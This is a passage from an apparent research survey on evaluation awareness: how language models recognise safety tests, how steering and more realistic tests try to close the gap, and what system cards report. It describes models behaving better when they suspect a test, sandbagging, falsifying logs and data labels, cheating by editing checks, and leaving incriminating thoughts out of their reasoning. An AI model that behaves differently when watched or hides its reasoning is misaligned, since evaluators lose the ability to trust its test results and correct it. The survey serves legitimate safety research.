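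Fan and colleagues also gave models a memory of their five most recent test records. In both this condition and its baseline, the prompt gave background on safety testing and encouraged the model to consider whether it was being tested. Models with the memory were 2.3 times as likely to mention an evaluation as those without it, and their safety scores were 19% higher. In a further condition, the researchers kept the memory but falsely suggested that the model was not being evaluated. The table gives the share of safe answers and, in brackets, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

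| Model | No cue | Told of the evaluation | Memory of tests | Memory and false denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) | 72% (6%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% (9%) | 100% (59%) | 99% (38%) | 96% (5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) | 74% (11%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) | 2% (7%) |

With the memory, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned an evaluation in 92% of cases but gave a safe answer in only 7%. After the false denial, Mistral Large hardly ever mentioned an evaluation, yet most of its answers were safe. It may have recognised the test without mentioning it, or the records of earlier harmful requests may have made it more careful for another reason. The description of the safety evaluation may also have been a hint.

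The study's claim about reasoning ability is weaker. Fan and colleagues report that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, recognised evaluations in 16% more cases than comparable models. This result comes from three pairs of models, and in the DeepSeek pair the cues raised recognition more in V3, the model without built-in reasoning. The study also counted recognition from the models' written remarks, and a model that writes more has more chances to make one. When Nayan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models and asked them to classify transcripts, the AUROC changed by less than 0.015.

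### Matched contexts

Nayan and colleagues measured the behaviour gap by changing only the framing of each request. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and another language model judged whether each answer complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. The average gap between the "graded" and "real" versions was only one percentage point, so the drop in the "graded" version by itself does not show that models behave better in tests.

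An average can hide large shifts in opposite directions. The researchers tested each model with four alternative framings, and 21 of the 140 resulting changes were statistically significant. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. Noise in the procedure can't explain a change that large, because the measured gap never exceeded 0.83 points when the researchers ran identical harmless prompts under both labels.

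The result depends on the grader, because the language model grader found 21 significant changes and a keyword search found only one. In a separate experiment on a small DeepSeek model, hard refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when 2,587 requests were reworded as hypothetical, but clear compliance barely changed and most answers were ambiguous.

The models that were best at telling test transcripts from real ones tended to change their compliance least when the framing changed (a rank correlation of −0.79). This was the only significant correlation among the study's measures, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for model size. Its direction is reassuring, but they tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and a correlation across models doesn't limit how much any one model's compliance can change with the framing. The result does show that a model's recognition score is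 a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour.

### Tests of ability and tests of safety

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) sorts a model's remarks about being tested by the supposed purpose of the test. Some remarks concern ability, such as whether the model can follow instructions, and others concern safety, such as whether the user is probing its boundaries. The experiment measured how often Qwen3-32B complied with requests from the FORTRESS dataset. When its reasoning mentioned a test, the model complied 32 percentage points more often if the remark concerned ability than if it concerned safety.

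This makes sense if a model tries to pass whatever test it thinks it is taking. But the requests themselves might explain the difference, since an obviously dangerous request is more likely to prompt both a remark about safety and a refusal.

To check whether the remarks caused the behaviour, the researchers inserted a sentence about testing into reasoning that had not mentioned it. Compared with a general sentence about being tested, all six sentences about safety increased compliance, by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of the five about ability reduced it. This is the opposite of the correlation between the remarks and compliance. The paper's conference abstract nevertheless describes 10 of the 11 shifts as in the "predicted direction" and calls the link causal. The two kinds of belief do predict different levels of compliance, but the results from the inserted sentences don't support the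 obvious explanation that the beliefs cause the difference.

The distinction also complicates attempts to suppress evaluation awareness. One intervention reduced safety remarks from 43.9% to 19.4% of all remarks about testing, and the compliance gap between the two kinds of remark grew to 45.5 points. A single figure for how much awareness has fallen would not show this change.

### Steering changes the distinguisher

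Evaluators who can't remove the signs of testing from their inputs can try to make the model ignore those signs by steering it, which means changing its activations or weights to strengthen or weaken a particular signal. Steering changes the model that plays the distinguishing game and leaves the inputs the same, whereas better tests make the inputs harder for the original model to tell apart.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered three open models with about 32 billion parameters each. They trained a probe to distinguish passages of reasoning that mentioned testing from passages that did not. They then edited the 800 rows of weights closest to the probe's direction by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction.

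As intended, the edit changed how often the models mentioned an evaluation. In QwQ-32B, the share of answers that did so rose from 17.7% to 57.9% with the edit towards awareness and fell to 0.8% with the opposite edit. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked the models to use a tool for harmful tasks such as forging a university transcript. The next table shows how often they complied when the request named a real institution.

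| Model | Edited towards unawareness | Unedited | Edited towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

QwQ and the DeepSeek model complied more when edited towards awareness of being tested, perhaps because a simulated forgery harms nobody. Qwen3 complied twice as often when edited towards unawareness. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that hidden test awareness had been reducing its compliance. If so, ordinary tests would make Qwen3 look much safer than it is. But the edit may instead have damaged its tendency to refuse, and the strongest edits towards unawareness were about five times as large as the strongest towards awareness.

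Different ways of suppressing test awareness can also have opposite effects on the same model. QwQ refused less when Feng and colleagues suppressed its remarks about testing, but complied less when Abdelnabi and Salem did so. The two studies used different tasks, but evaluators would need to know which result to believe before using either method to correct a test score.

The transfer bound shows where the new doubt comes in. Let p_real be the failure rate of the original model in deployment. Let q_test and q_real be the failure rates of the steered model in tests and in deployment. Then

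| p_real − q_test | ≤ | p_real − q_real | + | q_real − q_test |

Successful steering makes the last term small, because the steered model treats tests and real inputs alike. The other term on the right is new and measures how much the edit changes behaviour in deployment. It would be zero if the evaluators had tested the model they planned to release. If the steered model's rates in tests and deployment differ by 1 point, but the edit changes the deployment rate by 8 points, the test result could be wrong by up to 9 points.

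Nayan and colleagues tested whether any edit of similar size would have the same effect. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers moved the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, down when they steered towards deployment and up when they steered towards evaluation. Steering in random directions had no such effect. This rules out general disruption as the explanation, but the chosen direction might still represent something besides evaluation awareness.

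*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives an example of such a mixture. Its experiments applied four steering methods from Anthropic's model cards to Kimi-K2.5, an open model. Only the method based on the contrast between fiction and reality transferred to this model, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new method reduced harm whether it raised or lowered awareness, which is hard to explain if awareness alone controls the behaviour.

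Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with individual internal features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons and "cutesy" text recovered almost 22%. An evaluator who had tried only the features related to testing might have concluded that the model had stopped believing it was in a test.

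Evaluators can estimate the new term by running the original and steered models on the same real inputs. A large difference wouldn't always mean that the edit was faulty, because models often suspect a test even in real conversations, and removing that suspicion could change their answers. A small average difference would be more useful, but evaluators would need enough inputs to detect a change in rare failures. They would also need inputs that give the models real opportunities to cause harm, which are the most dangerous to run without safeguards.

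## Experiments that make tests look more like real use

Evaluators can change the tests instead of steering the model. Researchers have tried rewriting prompts, filtering out implausible turns, using real code and tools, and replaying real conversations. Strong models still recognise most tests built from invented scenarios. Replayed conversations are much harder to distinguish from real use, at least for the detectors researchers have tried.

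### Rewriting the prompt

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow, also called *StealthEval*, for rewriting tests so that a linear probe scores them as more like real use. The researchers started with 371 role-play prompts that cast the model as a character with a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt in a more conversational style, and the researchers kept the version that a probe from Nguyen and colleagues scored as most like real use. Six models then answered the originals and the rewrites, and judge models labelled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

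Rewriting the test prompts raised the average probe score by 30%, from 0.056 to 0.073, which was still below the 0.103 a prompt needed to count as real. The probe labelled 85.2% of the original prompts as tests and 73.6% of the rewrites. Rewriting tests doesn't change how often the probe mislabels real prompts, so its advantage fell by the difference, 11.6 percentage points.

The models' behaviour changed more. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25.49 percentage points, while honest answers rose by 12.63 and refusals by 12.82. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to evaluation awareness, but the rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and might want to blame something else, and the manager asks what happened. In the rewrite, a user says that they missed a deadline and asks what to tell their manager. Claude invented technical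 problems in the first case and recommended honesty in the second. Inventing an excuse is part of the assigned role in the first case but would help a real person lie in the second, so a model with no concept of testing could reasonably treat the two differently.

The researchers checked by hand that all 371 rewrites kept the original intent, and found that larger gains in probe score went with larger changes in behaviour. But turning a role play more completely into a request for advice might both raise the score and change the behaviour. To rule this out, they would need rewrites that raise the probe score and keep the role play. The rewriter was instructed to remove labels, lists and other formatting, so the probe may also have responded mainly to layout, which is Devbunova's concern about such probes.

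The paper calls benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds", but its own results suggest the opposite, because the models were more honest on the prompts that looked more like real use.

Rewriting did even less for tests of scheming, in which an AI agent has a chance to work secretly against its overseers. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt to disguise tests made by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. In these tests, an agent learns from a memo that the company's management doesn't share the goal in the agent's instructions, and finds that it can edit the file that controls its own monitoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the probability that each scenario was a test and gave its reasons, and an editor model used those reasons to rewrite the scenario.

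The estimates started between 0.90 and 0.98, and simple rewriting didn't lower them. Adding more documents, softer dilemmas, typos and an extra change of goal brought them down to between 0.80 and 0.90. Real prompts mostly scored between 0.10 and 0.35. Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.80 would therefore still separate the rewritten tests from nearly all the real prompts, for an advantage close to 1. (A commenter who had run similar experiments reported that Claude's estimates tend to jump from a high band to a low one, so a small drop may hide more progress than it seems to.)

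The judge's most common reason for calling a scenario a test, given 97% of the time, was that later instructions contradicted the agent's original ones, which is what the test is about. According to the post, the judge stopped calling the scenarios tests when the editor no longer had to preserve that contradiction. After three to five rounds of rewriting, the scenarios hardly worked as tests, but the judge still recognised them.

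### Filtering and redesigning simulated scenarios

Many alignment tests are now long simulated conversations instead of single prompts. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, gives an "auditor" model a short scenario description called a seed. The auditor plays the user and invents the tool results, while the target model tries to do the task.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, which checks each of the auditor's turns before the target sees it and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The developers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing language that implied a lack of oversight, and moving opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation.

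They tested these changes on 10 target models with two auditors and three judges. The detector here was the target's own remarks about being tested. On Claude models, the median relative drop in the awareness measure was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. If a model had mentioned testing in 20% of conversations, a 47.3% drop would bring that to about 10.5%.

The changes also made some of the tests less effective, because a model that doesn't notice an opportunity for drastic action looks as safe as one that refuses it. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the developers read those transcripts, they found that the opportunities had become so inconspicuous that some models missed or ignored them.

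Anthropic expected the changes to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Ivanov, a researcher who builds realistic alignment tests, wrote in an online comment that models still recognised conversations from the improved Petri as tests when asked directly. He gave no figures, but later experiments with direct comparisons support his claim.

### Real instructions, tools and code

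Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. Their detector was a judge model that ranked one test transcript and one real transcript by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly ranks the test as more realistic. It would be 50% if the judge could only guess, and 0% if it always identified the test.

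Their main experiment used five debugging scenarios in which the target might cheat by editing a test file. The real resources raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. If we treat the share of pairs the judge gets right as an AUROC, its best advantage fell from 0.70–0.91 to 0.19–0.34. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, perhaps because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't adjusting its behaviour to the signs of testing, or because too many of those signs remained.

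The resources were much less useful when the task itself looked suspicious. In one scenario, the target learns that a new model will replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown. With real resources alone, the win rate was near zero. A more detailed and plausible seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources brought it to 19.3%. In audits of a single chat message, giving the auditor real user messages as examples hardly helped.

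The judge also rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A low win rate on a dangerous task may therefore overstate how well the judge could tell tests from equally dangerous real transcripts.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* goes further by using the target model as the detector while the test is running. For each turn, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft a message or tool result. A copy of the target criticised the draft, the auditor revised it, and the copy chose the version that looked more like real use. The auditor ran four of these chains in parallel, with two revisions in each, and the copy picked the overall winner. The final judge was also a copy of the target.

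| Target and judge | Win rate before | Win rate after | Best advantage before | Best advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 to 0.72 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

The two advantage columns use the same conversion as before. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still identify the improved tests as tests more than 90% of the time.

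The improved tests also drifted from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, the score for how closely the conversation followed its seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to GPT-5.5's criticism, which took the test's purpose into account in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

In the more realistic versions of the tests, misbehaviour increased in three of the models but fell in GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 tended to take drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator, after it found documented wrongdoing and received a blunt order to stand down. The realistic versions no longer combined the wrongdoing with such an order, so GPT-5.5 might still take those actions if it met the same situation in deployment.

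For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the target inside the real software that connects it to a user's computer, such as Claude Code, and intercepted its messages. This method, called DISH, raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but raised GPT-5.5's only from 0.1% to 3%. Combining DISH with turn-by-turn criticism raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%.

They then removed most of the difference between the simulated and real tasks by starting each simulation from the first message of a real coding session. The best single method still left the win rates of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20%, so the best advantage was at least 0.37. In a similar experiment in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the best of the older judges picked out the simulation only 62% of the time. The two experiments used different simulators and sessions, but the gap in results would make sense if newer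 models are better at detecting simulations.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can start from a real conversation so that they don't have to invent most of the test. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, deleted everything after a chosen user message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. This replay matches real use exactly when the chosen message is the first in the conversation and is fresh and unedited.

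To measure recognition, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. GPT-5.2 had also written the replies in all three kinds of transcript.

| Kind of transcript | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% to 26.8% |

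This detector's advantage is at least 0.93 on the traditional tests but only 0.0026 on the replayed conversations, which is lower than with any of the methods for invented scenarios.

Even so, an advantage of 0.0026 is large compared with the failure rates that OpenAI wants to forecast. In the transfer bound, it would allow another 260 failures per 100,000 replies, which is more than the measured rate in GPT-5.4 for nearly all of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study. A stronger detector might also have a larger advantage.

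The comparison also leaves out two clues that could matter in practice. GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, but a model being tested before release would see replies in an older model's style, which can make a transcript look more or less like a test. OpenAI had also removed identifying details from all the conversations, including the real examples, so we can't tell from the result whether their absence would reveal a replay to a model that normally sees them.

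Forecasts are a more direct check because they compare behaviour. In 11 of 20 categories, replay gave a better forecast for GPT-5.4 than assuming the previous model's rate, but it was no better on average. It did worst on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

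Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the system that generated the replayed replies and the one that served real users. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by using old conversations. Both causes can produce errors even if the model can't distinguish the test from real use. Old data is a larger problem for outside evaluators. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

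To replay tool use, the team took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. Another GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session. The simulated ending won 11.6% of the comparisons without these resources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

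This result is encouraging for coding sessions with complete records. But GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated endings, so the judge was older than the model under test. The sample also included only sessions where OpenAI had the full state of the code, which it may not have for customers' work.

A replay of ordinary use also contains few opportunities for serious harm. LURE (live-usage replay evaluations), developed by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa, adds such an opportunity. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that LURE replays a real session in which a model used tools, then appends a test prompt. Ivanov says in an online comment that these tests were indistinguishable from production data, but he gives no recognition rate there.

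LURE leaves fewer places for clues that the model is being tested, since everything before the last prompt really happened. But the prompt that the model must decide how to act on is still invented. If a user has spent an hour fixing a payment form and suddenly asks the model to disable its own monitoring, the real history may make the request stand out more.

### Tuning against one detector

A test that one detector can't distinguish from real use may still be obvious to another. Petri 2.0 led models to write less about testing, but direct questions could still reveal that they recognised the tests. With DISH, the judges found the transcripts more realistic, but the models mentioned testing about as often as before. An evaluator's conclusion about either method would therefore have depended on which measure they used.

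Selecting tests by a detector's ratings makes the detector's errors a bigger problem. If evaluators write seven versions of a test and keep the one the detector rates most realistic, that version may be the most realistic, or it may be the one the detector overrates most. Each additional version is another chance for such an error.

The same thing can happen when an auditor can rewind the conversation. If the target says it suspects a test, the auditor can go back and try something else, and the evaluators may then report only the last attempt. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that the target may still have been aware of the test in that attempt without the auditor noticing.

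Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target model as the detector, which has a clear advantage because the target is the model the tests have to fool. But the same model also criticises the test, selects the final version and judges the result. A good score shows only that the model didn't identify the test when asked, and a probe on its activations might still identify it. A model that was gaming its tests could also recommend changes that left a recognisable clue. The researchers saw no sign of this but didn't test for it.

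Evaluators can widen the distinguisher class by training a new detector each time they improve the tests. Williams and colleagues did a version of this with their tool simulator, alternating over eight rounds between improving the simulator's prompt and improving the judge's. This is better evidence than success against a fixed judge, but it covers only the prompts they tried with one model.

### One round of a detection loop

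One of Kissane and colleagues' scenarios shows how such a loop works. A software library has a real bug that stops it from formatting tables on web pages. One of its automated checks also contains a condition that no correct code could satisfy. The user asks the model to make the check pass by changing only the code, and the evaluators want to know whether the model changes the check instead. With invented numbers, one round might go like this:

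1. The evaluators generate 200 of these conversations and collect 200 real debugging sessions of similar length. They set half of each group aside.
2. They train a detector on the other half. On the transcripts they set aside, it labels 80% of the tests and 10% of the real sessions as tests, so its advantage is 0.70.
3. They look for the clues it uses, and find that the invented codebases have only four files and no unrelated problems.
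4. They replace each invented codebase with a real one from just before somebody fixed the bug. They keep the impossible condition and the user's instruction.
5. They run the new version on an older model that often cheats. If it used to cheat in 40% of conversations but now never reaches the impossible condition, the rewrite has ruined the test.
6. They run the old detector on the new tests. It labels only 25% of them as tests and still mislabels 10% of the real sessions, so its advantage is now 0.15.
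7. They train a new detector on the new tests. It labels 60% of them as tests, with the same 10% of mistakes, so its advantage is 0.50. It has learned that simulated tool results sometimes contradict each other, for example when a search lists a file that the model then can't open.

If the evaluators stopped at step 6, they would report an advantage of 0.15 even though a detector with an advantage of 0.50 exists. The new clue is realistic. When Kissane and colleagues used real codebases, the judge flagged tests as "too clean" much less often but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the larger environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of.

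In the next round, the evaluators could run the tools on an actual copy of the codebase. They should keep both old detectors and run them on each new version, in case a later fix brings back an earlier clue.

The loop resembles the proof that a simulator can fool any bounded class of detectors, but here a fix can add a new clue, so the loop may never end. When no detector succeeds any more, the evaluators know only that the detectors they trained have failed. If each detector read one conversation at a time, for instance, a model that remembers several might still recognize the tests.

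The impossible condition may be a clue that the evaluators can't remove. If such conditions hardly ever occur in real projects, a detector can look for them directly, however authentic the rest of the codebase is. The evaluators could build the tests from real projects that contain contradictory checks. These tests would be harder to recognise, but they would cover only contradictions that people have already made by accident.

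Disguises that work against today's detectors can also stop working. The post *rephrasing reduces eval awareness*, about disguising maths benchmarks, warns that if evaluators adopt rephrasing widely, rephrased tests will enter the training data and later models will learn to recognise them. Evaluators would then have to run the loop again with the new model as a detector.

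## Observations from release testing and real use

Developers and outside testers also come across evaluation awareness while checking new models for other problems. Developers publish some of these findings in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Recent cards show that strong models suspect they are in a test often enough to weaken the evidence from those tests. Few cards give enough information to work out how much this suspicion changes the models' behaviour.

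### Remarks during release tests

Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Apollo first saw spontaneous remarks about testing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1–2% of cases. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, which use simulated users and tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks about 10–15% of the time, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. The rate depended heavily on the test set. On one set of invented scenarios meant to tempt the model, which closely resembled its training material, the rate rose from 20% to 80% late in training.

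Anthropic then suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during Sonnet 4.5's alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn reports that when some of these features were suppressed, the model remarked on testing much less often and showed more misaligned behaviour. We would expect this if the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test. Hobbhahn adds that questions about causation remain. Steering experiments on open models also show that such edits can change more than a model's awareness of being tested.

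Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning instead. Removing remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning increased its covert misbehaviour, and inserting such remarks into reasoning that had none decreased it. The effect was statistically clear but only partial. Hobbhahn suggests that deleting the visible remarks may leave some hidden awareness in place.

Apollo reached a more pessimistic conclusion about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model showed so much evaluation awareness that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic ran its own suppression experiment on this model. According to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere.

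Anthropic offers two explanations. One is that Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in deployment than it did in the original tests. The other is that checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse. If so, it would be just as cautious with a real attacker, which would mean that the original tests were accurate and the suppression removed a useful defence.

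A model that recognises a test can also inflate its ability score by looking for the test's answers. Opus 4.6 sometimes did this on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in one configuration and reran those problems with the leaks removed. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Apollo had the same difficulty testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as it had with Opus 4.6. According to Apollo's figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

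In one of these tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given so much awareness and only three days of testing. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model will falsify data in at least one situation. Astra's low rate could mean that it is more honest, or that it more often worked out what Apollo was looking for.

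### Recognition without remarks

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of suspicion in the model's activations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that system card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The summary also gives a breakdown by turn:

| Signs of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
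|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Remark only | 0.8% |
| Internal signs and a remark | 0.3% |

The model's words alone showed awareness in 1.1% of turns. The internal analysis found it in another 6.5%, so the model didn't mention its awareness in about six in seven of the clear cases. But the internal analysis also found no clear sign of awareness in about three quarters of the turns where the model remarked on it. Both methods miss many cases, so neither rate is an upper limit on how often the model recognizes an evaluation.

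Anthropic has since changed the measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools now examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts reached this score for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These four figures use the same scale, so the rise across them is meaningful, but they can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 29%, which didn't require a link to a choice.

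Two measures of evaluation awareness can change in opposite directions for the same model. Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but Petri results indicated the opposite. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong.

Other reports describe evaluation awareness without giving a usable figure. Anthropic describes voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized". In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi interprets Google's safety report on that model as also showing much higher awareness, with mixed evidence on whether it matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and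 DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated.

### Reasoning about graders and rewards

A model can think about how it will be graded without deciding that it is in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. One form is suspecting an alignment test. Another is following an instruction only because a monitor might notice a violation, which would be a bad reason in deployment too.

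The study follows OpenAI's o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model was rewarded for succeeding at difficult tasks. This stage came before any safety training and contained no alignment scenarios, yet the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, though metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, because it also occurred in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

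This suggests that removing test-like examples from alignment training won't be enough to prevent evaluation awareness. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Hobbhahn believes most of the awareness came from alignment training. In a separate small training run, Apollo and OpenAI removed every example containing remarks about evaluation, and the remarks still increased.

The incentives in a test also affect how much a model reasons about whether it is being evaluated. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score would prevent its deployment, so it has a reason to underperform. Its reasoning about evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would prevent deployment. How often a model reasons about evaluation in one test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will do so in another.

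### Less recognition or less talk

After the reinforcement learning stage, o3 went through further training, including alignment training. OpenAI's comparison of the model before and after this training shows why a fall in voiced awareness is hard to interpret:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
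| Underperforming to avoid a bad outcome | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

On the log test, the further training seems to have worked very well. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which. In a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

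Counting a model's remarks about being tested also requires knowing the words it uses. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be grading it, and "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with alignment. The researchers found these uses only by reading many transcripts. A search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

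Some newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed these instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to write down incriminating information. The news site Transformer notes that Astra's true rate of evaluation awareness may therefore be higher than the rate it voices. Anthropic's training accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which could have taught those models to leave out thoughts that look bad to a reader.

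### From recognition to behaviour

A short calculation shows how far awareness can distort a test result. Suppose a model's behaviour depends only on whether it believes it is in a test, and that it behaves badly at rate s when it believes this and at rate u when it doesn't. Let h be the share of tests it takes for tests, and f the share of real inputs it takes for tests. Then

p_test = h × s + (1 − h) × u

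p_real = f × s + (1 − f) × u

and subtracting one from the other gives

p_test − p_real = (h − f) × (s − u)

The factor h − f is the model's advantage if we treat its belief as its guess. The factor s − u is the effect of the belief on behaviour. If either factor is zero, there is no behaviour gap. Most system cards report only an estimate of h, and that estimate often counts only cases where the model states its belief.

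This is close to cheema's objection to the Mythos 5.2 card. The 43% figure concerns transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, but Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse awareness made those choices.

An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how much models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2 but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.

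If the 27-point drop came entirely from the belief, an advantage of 0.4 would make cheating on this task about 11 points less common in tests than in deployment. The true effect could be larger if Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, or smaller if the line itself prompted better behavior regardless of the belief. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather obvious trap.

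### The same behaviour in tests and real use

To compare Astra with real traffic, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and used another model to simulate the tool results. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra and Sol worked on the same tasks with the same simulator, so the choice of inputs can't explain the difference between them. Either Astra recognised more of the simulations or it mentioned them more often in its reasoning.

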